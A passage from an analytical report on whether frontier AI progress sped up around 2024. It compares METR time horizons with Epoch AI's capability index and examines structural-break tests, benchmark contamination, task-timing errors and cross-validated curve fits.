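| 5 to 6 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.51 |
| 6 to 7 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 7 to 8 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

In the new units, the steepening curve no longer accelerates. Growth in the other two series gradually slows, but the break after the fourth reading is still obvious. For the slope change, the gain rises from 0.78 to 1.30, and it would double if the readings were very close to the break.

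So whether AI progress is "exponential" or "steadily accelerating" depends on the units, but whether it has a sharp break does not. But frontier models come out months apart, so a smooth curve that bends quickly between two releases looks the same as a sharp break. The argument also assumes that *g* is smooth. If the existing scale has a sharp bend, perhaps where one group of tests takes over from another, steady progress would appear to break when models reached that point.

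### A distortion that both scales could share

Such a bend is plausible because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. Kwa writes that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean toward areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Developers targeted the same skills when they trained reasoning models. If the harder tests on a scale concentrate on those skills, models will seem to improve faster than they do at other kinds of work.

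The ECI and the time horizon could both contain this distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures. Ho and colleagues found that ECI-style capability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. That could be because both measure general capability, or because both depend on the same narrow set of skills.

METR's suite switches from SWAA to HCAST tasks at about one minute, and Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates change abruptly there. If a given improvement produces a larger gain on HCAST than on SWAA, steady progress would appear to speed up as models crossed that boundary. But GPT-4 already had a horizon of several minutes in March 2023, a year before the apparent acceleration, so the switch cannot fully explain it. It could still contribute, because the curve for a model near the boundary depends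 on tasks from both sides.

Forecasters could look for a bend in the scale itself by studying models behind the frontier. Such a bend should affect every company's models when they reach a certain score, whatever the date or training method. If reasoning training caused the change instead, small reasoning models should depart from the old trend even at low scores. Measures that don't use benchmark questions, such as pretraining loss, provide another check.

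### The case against METR's tasks

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon has too many flaws to support any meaningful conclusion. Many of his objections concern the human timings. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional networks and got around three successful timings per task. It also paid them by the hour, so slow work earned more, although it gave bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest.

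The timings seem long for people who know the work well. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors problems from METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. A "five-hour task" might therefore take an expert an hour or less. METR accepts this, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of the times as those of a new hire or a freelancer with little background knowledge.

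If every time is five times too long, every horizon is also five times too long, and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the error probably isn't constant. Experts may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true trend shallower. If true task length grows only as the 0.8 power of METR's estimate, every doubling time becomes 25% longer. Forecasts of when AI will manage month-long projects would then move later, but the doubling times before and after a break would lengthen by the same proportion. Witkin's objection therefore weakens long-range extrapolation more than it weakens the claim that the pace changed in 2024.

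Contamination is different because it can help some models more than others. Witkin traced 35 of the HCAST task families that METR used and found that 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions, which developers may have included in training data. In an analysis for METR (2026), Barry found that removing the 15% of tasks that were public changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, was an exception. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because it had done well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. For most earlier models, the effect is too small to account for a change in 2024.

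Witkin also argues that the tasks are unlike real work. A program scores them, nobody else is involved, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But success rates improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner tasks, which matters more for a question about pace than the low success rate on the messier ones.

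Human time is also an imperfect guide to what is difficult for AI. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, while other tasks would take people an extremely long time but AI very little. Kwa reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, though better-paid jobs should usually take longer. Kwa says the reason is still unclear.

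The most relevant challenge to a claim about pace comes from data on work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the extrapolation from June to October 2026. This matters for pace because a constant gap would not affect the trend. The growing gap suggests that benchmarks recently overstated progress on real work, but five months of data from one company can't establish whether they also did so in 2024.

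### Too few long tasks for the models of 2026

The time horizon is least reliable for the newest models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the frontier moved from about one hour to four hours during 2025, but the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Version 1.1 has more long tasks, but people have timed few of them, and none is longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the resulting 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

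When there are few long tasks, small modeling choices have large effects. Barry recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved. Under a logistic curve, failure on a very easy task is almost impossible, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are too few very long tasks to correct it. With other reasonable curves, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

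Errors in task length have a similar effect. Barry found that a typical estimate made without timing anyone could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and about a fifth were wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates in a noisy list are likely to be too high. Barry's rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% but makes little difference to models before Opus 4.5. In March 2026, METR also corrected a calculation mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

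These problems mostly make the newest horizons too long, so they could create a false acceleration in 2026. They can't easily explain a bend in 2024, when the best models' horizons were well within the suite's range. It is less clear whether they could explain an acceleration in 2025. Kwa's note includes a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that systematic errors in the untimed long tasks could distort estimates of acceleration that year.

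The ECI also depends on a supply of harder tests. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points above GPT-5. To rate a model like that, Epoch AI needs at least four benchmarks on which the model scores below 90%. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few good scores are available at first to calibrate them. The newest ECI scores may therefore change as more models take the same tests.

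METR published its own response on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

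Tasks like these make the suite more realistic, but they change what it measures. If models improve more slowly at judgment than at coding, adding judgment tasks at the top of the scale would make progress appear to slow, just as a shift toward mathematics and code could have made it appear to speed up in 2024.

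## Testing for a break in the trend

A line that can bend once always fits the data at least as well as a straight one. To claim that AI progress sped up in 2024, a forecaster has to show that the bend improves the fit by more than chance would. Epoch AI ran the best-known test in December 2025 and published the scores, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

### Epoch AI's two-segment line

Epoch AI started with ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The public index left out models from before 2023, so Epoch AI re-estimated it with some older models included. It excluded models from before December 2021 because it had only two from 2019 and 2020. Of the 149 models, 17 made up the frontier series. The last column of the table shows how far each score lies from Epoch AI's fitted line.

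| Model | Release date | ECI | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 104.0 | −5.9 |
| GLaM | 13 December 2021 | 109.0 | −1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 28 January 2022 | 110.0 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | +5.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.6 | −1.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.3 | −2.2 |
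| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.3 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 May 2024 | 132.3 | +1.0 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.4 | +0.4 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 April 2025 | 144.0 | −0.9 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | +1.6 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.8 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 | −0.3 |

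The fitted line has the equation

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* · max(0, *t* − τ)

where *y* is the score, *t* is the release date and τ is the breakpoint. Before τ, the last term is zero and the score rises by *b* points a year. After τ, it rises by *b* + *c*. The two parts meet at τ, so the line can bend but can't jump.

For any given τ, a standard formula gives the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that minimize the sum of squared distances from the line. No formula gives τ itself, so Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the series, and chose the date with the smallest sum. Refitting the 17 scores at a few of those dates shows how the search works.

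| Breakpoint | Squared error | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 237 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 14 March 2023 | 216 | 7.7 | 12.4 |
| 12 September 2023 | 173 | 7.2 | 14.1 |
| 8 April 2024 (best) | 138 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| 12 September 2024 | 159 | 9.1 | 16.8 |

The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024, with a slope 1.85 times as steep afterward. But the fit depends only weakly on the exact date. A break on the day OpenAI released o1-preview keeps about four-fifths of the improvement in fit over a straight line.

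To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI used a bootstrap. It drew many random samples from the full set of models, allowing repeats, and each time found the new frontier series and searched for the best date again. The middle 90% of the results gave these ranges:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 6 | 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 13 | 18 |
| Speedup | 1.3x | 3.1x |
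| Breakpoint | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

The breakpoint could therefore lie anywhere in a 17-month range, and April 2024 is toward the late end of it. Wide ranges are common, and their width depends on the method. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen 2012), a set of lecture slides on these tests, dates a possible break in a forecasting model of US economic growth. One method gives a 90% interval of three years (1979 to 1982), and another gives one of thirty years (1981 to 2011).

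### What the fit is worth as odds

Epoch AI compared the bent line with the straight one using AIC and BIC. Both scores start from *n* ln(*RSS*/*n*), where *n* is the number of points and *RSS* is the sum of squared errors. For each parameter, AIC adds 2 and BIC adds ln *n*, which is about 2.8 for 17 points. The straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four, including τ.

| | Fit term | AIC | BIC |
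|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 44.8 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Bent line | 35.6 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The bent line scores better on both AIC and BIC. Forecasters convert a difference in AIC into a ratio of support by dividing it by two and raising *e* to that power, which here gives *e*^2.6, or 13.5 to 1. For BIC, the ratio is 5.7 to 1. This approximates a Bayes factor, the number by which people should multiply their prior odds to account for the evidence. A skeptic who started at 4 to 1 against a break would end at about 1.4 to 1 in favor, or a probability of 59%.

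Even these odds are probably too high, because AIC tends to favor complicated curves when there are few data points. A common correction for small samples reduces the 13.5 to between 2 and 4, depending on whether the size of the errors counts as a parameter.

Epoch AI also resampled the 17 frontier points 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better than the straight one on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. These percentages overstate the evidence for a bend. A sample of 17 drawn with repeats contains only about 11 different models on average, but the formulas still count 17 points, so they penalize the bent line's extra parameters too lightly. More importantly, every sample comes from data that already contain the bend, so resampling can show that the bend doesn't depend on one or two models, but not how often a steady trend would produce a bend this large by chance.

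### Paying for the search

Economists have a standard test for that question, named after Gregory Chow, for cases where the date of the possible break is known in advance. As Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, explains, it compares the squared error with and without a break. For one added coefficient, here the change in slope, the statistic is

*F* = (*RSS* without break − *RSS* with break) / (*RSS* with break / (*n* − 3))

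For Epoch AI's series, *F* is (237 − 138) / (138 / 14), or 10.0. If the true trend were straight and the errors were independent and equally large on average, an *F* of at least 10 would occur about 0.7% of the time.

But Epoch AI chose 8 April 2024 after looking at the data, because that date gave the best fit. Someone who tries thousands of dates will usually find one where random errors look like a bend, so the 0.7% is too low. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains the mathematical problem: a steady trend has no break date to estimate, so the usual probability tables don't apply.

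The remedy is to calculate *F* at every candidate date, take the largest value, and compare it with the largest values that a steady trend would produce. For one coefficient in a large sample, Zivot gives the usual 5% threshold as 3.84 for a known date and 8.85 for a date found by searching the middle 70% of the data.

Epoch AI's result of 10.0 also exceeds the higher threshold, but not by much. That threshold is meant for tests with many observations and no explanatory variable that keeps rising, whereas Epoch AI had 17 observations and used time as its explanatory variable.

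In a small sample, the standard large-sample tables can make the evidence for a break look stronger than it is. Hansen tested the growth model on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 and found a maximum statistic of 27. According to the tables, a maximum that large would occur only 0.8% of the time if there were no break. Hansen then kept the explanatory data fixed, replaced the outcomes with random noise that contained no break, and ran the whole search again. Over at least 1,000 repetitions, 10.6% of the maximums were as large as the real one. The evidence for a break was therefore unconvincing, even though the series was about twelve times as long as Epoch AI's.

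For Epoch AI's 17 dates, a geometric bound that allows for both the small sample and the rising time variable increases the probability from 0.7% to about 4%, so the break is still statistically significant, but barely. The 4% figure is rough because the errors clearly aren't equal in size. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for three quarters of the remaining squared error, and all three came out before the break.

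*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a more recent analysis, shows how much the correction can matter in this field. It measured how well models design AI experiments when another program writes the code, based on how little computation a model needed to match human experts and how good its final result was. The search placed a break in both measures at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025.

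On final results, the maximum *F* was 7.2. The break would have looked clear if the date had been fixed in advance, because the 5% threshold for a test of this kind would then be about 4. The corrected probability was 12%, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend. They accepted a break in computational efficiency, however, where the doubling time fell from 14 months to 3. Their 95% interval for the new doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months when they searched for the date again in every resample, and 2.3 to 4.8 months when they treated the date as known.

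### An older test that needs no search

Chow's other test fits a line to the early data alone and checks whether the later data miss the forecast by more than expected. In the ECI series, a line fitted to the nine models up to May 2024 rises by 8.3 points a year. It predicts a score of 142.7 in mid-November 2025, with a 90% range of about 132 to 153. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, just above that range.

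But the formal test, applied to all eight later models together, shows nothing unusual. Its *F* is about 0.8, below the 5% threshold of 3.7. The early scores are so scattered that the later ones would have had to miss the forecast by much more to reach that threshold. Someone who made the forecast in mid-2024 could have noticed a year and a half later that progress was running ahead of it, but could not have ruled out noise with this test.

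Ho and colleagues made a similar but less formal check. They extrapolated the trend from the start of September 2024 and found that the extrapolation slightly underestimated the next year's models. They said they chose this date because it came right before the first reasoning models.

### A detector with many false alarms

Ho and colleagues tested their break-finding method on simulated histories in which they knew whether and when AI progress had sped up. In a typical run, they generated hundreds of models and 30 benchmarks, scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and added noise. In some histories the models began to improve 2, 4 or 8 times as fast on a certain date, and in others the pace never changed. The method estimated the models' capabilities from the benchmark scores and then fit a line with one bend. It counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the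 bend was at least a chosen multiple, such as two, of the slope before it.

With moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the histories that had none. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

Because the method has a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6, even if the method never missed one. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

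When they ran it on real models released since 2023, they found a breakpoint in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 of their units a year (about 8.4 to 16.4 ECI points), a 1.95x speedup that falls just short of their 2x threshold. Narrowly missing the threshold has little significance in itself, because 2x is only a round number. The false-alarm rate may also be lower here than in their trials, since the real series continued for well over a year after the break. However, both this analysis and Epoch AI's use the same scoring method on largely the same benchmark data, and Epoch AI staff worked on both, so this result doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's.

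The estimated speedup and the date of the break also depend on where the series starts. Adding the older models reduced the speedup to about 1.7x and moved the break to mid-2024.

### Where the earlier trend begins

The simplest way to estimate the earlier pace is to draw a line from some starting model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 3 Pro, the frontier rose by about 17 points a year. The table shows how the apparent speedup depends on the starting model.

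| Starting model | Points a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 8 December 2021 | 10.3 | 1.7x |
| GLaM, 13 December 2021 | 8.3 | 2.0x |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 5.0 | 3.4x |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.3 | 5.1x |

Starting five days later, with GLaM instead of Gopher, lowers the earlier pace by two points a year. Fitting a line through all the models is less sensitive to the starting model than joining two of them, but the result still depends on it. If the series begins with GPT-3.5 and the break stays at 8 April 2024, the slopes before and after the break become 4.5 and 16.0 points a year, a speedup of 3.6x instead of 1.85x. The break also becomes much clearer, with *F* rising from 10 to about 60.

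The three oldest models therefore make the acceleration look smaller and less certain, but their scores are also the least reliable. The interval around Gopher's score runs from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with all estimates from before 2023. Still, leaving these models out because the result then looks cleaner would be another kind of search. Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change substantially without the pre-2023 data.

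The early scores don't follow a straight line either. The frontier rose 14.6 points in the 14 weeks from Gopher to GPT-3.5, then only 8 points in the two years from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. The figure of "about 8 points a year" averages these two periods, and the frontier never rose at that pace for long.

There could have been an earlier break in 2022, from fast to slow. Hansen describes methods by the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron for series with several breaks. One approach finds the strongest break, splits the series there, and tests each part again. Epoch AI's series has only six models before April 2024, which is too few for a useful test for an earlier break.

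The start date also matters for policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a possible warning threshold for AI companies, which a model would cross if it caused progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The paper recommends fixing the baseline period in advance, because if companies kept updating it, steadily accelerating progress would also raise the trend and might never cross the threshold. But a fixed baseline can be misleading too. If it ran from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pace of progress over the following year and a half would already meet the fivefold requirement.

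### How much of the bend comes from GPT-4

GPT-4 is the most obvious possible cause of a false break, because it came ahead of the trend and made the following year look slow. It lies 5.3 points above Epoch AI's fitted line, which rises 8.3 points a year and so took nearly eight more months to reach that level.

Removing GPT-4 from the series barely changes the result. With the break kept at 8 April 2024, the slopes are 8.3 and 16.0 points a year, and *F* rises from 10 to about 14. GPT-4 came out near the middle of the early period, so it raises the whole early line without changing its slope much. The frontier also rose slowly before and after GPT-4. Without GPT-4, it would have risen by only about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus.

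GPT-4's early arrival therefore explains the fivefold speedup in the comparison that starts in March 2023, but not the near doubling in Epoch AI's fit.

The date assigned to GPT-2 affects whether METR's time horizons show a speedup. In Epoch AI's copy of the original data, horizons rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in November 2019 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, then to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The average doubling time was about 173 days before GPT-4 and 171 days after it, so there was no speedup. If GPT-2 is dated to OpenAI's first announcement in February 2019 instead, the earlier doubling time becomes 211 days and the speedup about 1.2x.

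Horizons grew faster after early 2024, but they had hardly grown in the year before. Much of the difference averages out when the trend after GPT-4 includes both the slow year and the faster growth that followed. More of the acceleration remains in METR's revised measurements, which lowered GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes and raised that of Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes. With these figures, horizons doubled every 190 days before GPT-4 and every 151 days after it, a speedup of about 1.3x, or 1.5x with the earlier date for GPT-2.

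### The break in METR's time horizons

METR's researchers had suggested an acceleration before Epoch AI did. In March 2025, they put the long-run doubling time at about seven months and said growth might have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues give the faster doubling time as four months, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast. That estimate was based on only about six models.

An earlier version of the same paper gives a reason for doubt. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) excluded the very short tasks and compared growth since 2023 with growth since 2019. The two rates were within 11% of each other. The period since 2023 includes the flat year after GPT-4, which offsets some of the faster growth that followed.

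The revised task suite strengthened the case. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 95% intervals, in days, for some of the doubling times already mentioned.

| Models released | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

On the original suite, the intervals for the first two rows overlap heavily. On the revised suite, the whole interval for models since 2023 lies below the original interval for the full period. METR gives no interval for the fastest figures, which depend on the fewest models. The rows also cover overlapping periods, so they can't show when the pace changed or whether it changed suddenly. A doubling time that shortened a little every year would produce the same pattern.

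Epoch AI applied its own break test to METR's original data and found a 40% speedup starting in October 2024. On the ECI, it found a 90% speedup starting six months earlier.

An independent refit of METR's data on frontier models put the break earlier. It also compared a straight line with a bent one on a logarithmic scale, and the bent line had the better BIC. To see how stable the date was, the analyst removed a random fifth of the models several thousand times and searched for the break again each time. The median breakpoint was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May. But the earliest 5% were at or before the start of 2023, and almost all of the latest dates were around the release of GPT-4o in mid-May.

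The narrow cluster of break dates in spring 2024 overstates the precision, because each trial kept four fifths of the models and so shared most of its data with the others. For a well-behaved estimate, removing a fifth of the data produces a spread only about half as wide as a full bootstrap would. Epoch AI also used METR data, but its October date falls outside the refit's range, so neither analysis reliably identifies the month.

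The time-horizon scale also has a problem near the supposed break. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time people need for a task is a strong predictor of its difficulty for AI across METR's suite as a whole, but a weak one for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. The paper concludes that jumps in time horizon within that range need to be interpreted differently from jumps elsewhere.

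On the original suite, every leading model from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 had a horizon in that range. o1 was the first to exceed it, at 39 minutes, in December 2024. Doubling the horizon from 5 to 10 minutes may therefore represent a different amount of progress than doubling it from one hour to two, and METR's series moves from one part of the scale to the other just after the proposed break. The ECI is better evidence of a bend in 2024 because it doesn't depend on human task times.

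## Comparing a break with a jump and with a smooth curve

Epoch AI's December 2025 test compared only two shapes, a straight line and a line with one bend. The bent line can fit better even when the trend has no break, as the invented steepening curve from the start of the report shows. That curve speeds up gradually, yet the best straight line through it has a squared error of 42, while a line bent at the midpoint has a squared error of 2. The bent line's slope goes from 4 to 8 points per half-year, which makes the gradual speedup look like a sudden doubling of the rate.

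In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore compared eight shapes on four measures of capability.

### Eight curves, four measures

The first measure was the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the revised task suite. Epoch AI built the third from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a mock AIME, using the same kind of equation as the ECI but with a difficulty and a slope for every question. The fourth was a similar index made from WeirdML V2, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

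In the formulas below, *y* is the score and *t* is the number of years since the first model in the series.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Stays the same |
| Reasoning split | *a*₁ + *b*₁*t* for non-reasoning models, *a*₂ + *b*₂*t* for reasoning models | Can change, and the level can jump too |
| Piecewise line | *a* + *bt*, or the same line with one bend if BIC prefers it | Can change once, with no jump |
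| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Rises without limit as *t* approaches *t*₀ |

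On the time-horizon measure, *y* is a logarithm, so the straight line means exponential growth in hours and the exponential means much faster growth. Epoch AI also required the smooth curves to be straight or to bend upward. None of the eight levels off, so the comparison could not reveal a coming plateau.

The choice of AI models can also affect which curve fits best, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first was the usual frontier series. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third used the best score available on each day, and the fourth filled in daily values along a straight line between consecutive records. The daily versions matter because companies now release models more often, and if every release counts equally, a busy six months influences the fit more than a quiet year.

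### Predicting models that the curve has not seen

Epoch AI judged the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and used it to predict later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. It scored the predictions mainly by their root mean square error (a typical miss, with large misses counting extra) over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI chose the six-month window beforehand, as long enough to test a real forecast but short enough for the limited history available.

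Predicting new data is harder than fitting known data, because a curve with more parameters can fit noise in past results. In the September 2026 scores, for example, fourteen models set ECI records from GPT-4 through GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and four more did so in the following six months. The table shows typical errors, in ECI points, for three shapes fitted to the first fourteen.

| Shape | Error on the 14 models fitted | Error on the next four |
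|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Quadratic | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Separate lines before and from 12 September 2024 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The quadratic fits the past data better than the straight line but predicts less accurately. It overestimates all four new models, including Claude Fable 5 by about 5 points. The separate lines do best at both fitting and predicting, but a single cutoff is weak evidence, so Epoch AI averaged over many.

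Even cross-validation uses some information that a forecaster wouldn't have had at the time. New results slightly change the ECI scores of old models, so the earlier data partly reflect later results. The reasoning split also depends on hindsight. In August 2024, nobody outside the companies could have drawn its second line, because no reasoning model was available. Although the split's success is evidence about the shape of the series, it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the break.

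### Three measures with a break and one without

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split performed best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. These findings held across the four ways of preparing the data.

The top-ranked curve led the runners-up only narrowly. Epoch AI tested the ranking by dropping one observation at a time (or a tenth of the daily data), and counted any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI calls this procedure approximate, and 5% is a lenient standard. On each measure, several accelerating curves did well, so the data support faster growth but don't show which curve it follows.

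*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a separate analysis of the revised time-horizon data, also found that four shapes fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. It compared them with a leave-one-out score, which measures how well each observation can be predicted from the rest. Most observations have neighbors on both sides in time, so this score mainly tests how well a curve fills gaps. Epoch AI's expanding window is the better guide for choosing a forecast, but it averages far fewer independent tests.

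The three measures also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the ECI now draws on 59 benchmarks, including METR's time horizons, WeirdML V2 and most of the tests behind the mathematics index.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. One is that the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. If so, the acceleration is real but uneven across kinds of work. The other is that the WeirdML data include only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, which makes the earlier trend hard to measure, so a break could go unnoticed.

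If someone ran more models from 2022 and 2023 on WeirdML, the line would stay straight under the first explanation but could bend under the second. Until then, WeirdML is only weak evidence against a general acceleration, and the three positive results are weak evidence for one because those measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check automatically.

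Epoch AI also publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics, software engineering and computer security, but its *Domain-specific ECI* cautions against using them for long-term trends. The method puts every field on the same scale as the general index, so the scores would not show a whole field falling behind.

### Does sorting by type build in the answer?

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the analysis for the ECI alone. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

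The sorting rule counted every model up to GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven named models such as o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It counted every later model as reasoning. Thirteen reasoning models and ten non-reasoning models set records within their own group, and each line runs through one of these two sets.

Sorting models by type has a clear advantage over the December test because it involves no search for a breakpoint and so needs no correction for one. But someone chose the categories after seeing that reasoning models scored well. The categories are also untidy, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because companies began to use more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning over the same few months.

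The simplest check is to sort the same scores in other ways. Each row of the table compares a different earlier trend with the same reasoning line.

| Models in the earlier trend | Points a year | Jump on 12 September 2024 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning records, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 2.2x |
| The same without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 4.9 | 1.3x |
| Overall records before 12 September 2024 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 6.2x |

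Sorting by type does not create the break, because splitting by date alone (last row) makes both the jump and the speedup larger. The jump appears in every version, but the speedup ranges from slight to very large.

The middle row conflicts with the assumption that each group followed a straight line. Non-reasoning models barely improved in the year after GPT-4, then gained almost 11 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. Adding GPT-3.5 at its earlier score of 118.6 brings the average back to about 6 points a year, with or without GPT-4, so GPT-4 alone doesn't explain the slow long-run average. But much of the speedup happened among non-reasoning models. Perhaps techniques developed for reasoning models also improved the others, or something else changed in early 2024.

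Comparing closely related models provides some evidence for a jump without relying on trend lines. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3 and released it 25 days after V3. R1 scored 139.7, compared with 133.1 for V3. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of the same Qwen3 model on the same day, and the "thinking" version scored 5.7 points higher. In both cases, the 90% intervals don't overlap. However, the thinking version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only about a point higher than the standard version.

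The trend looks different when models are sorted by company. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, that the industry's break came from OpenAI's models. These began improving faster in 2024 and then dominated the frontier, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025.

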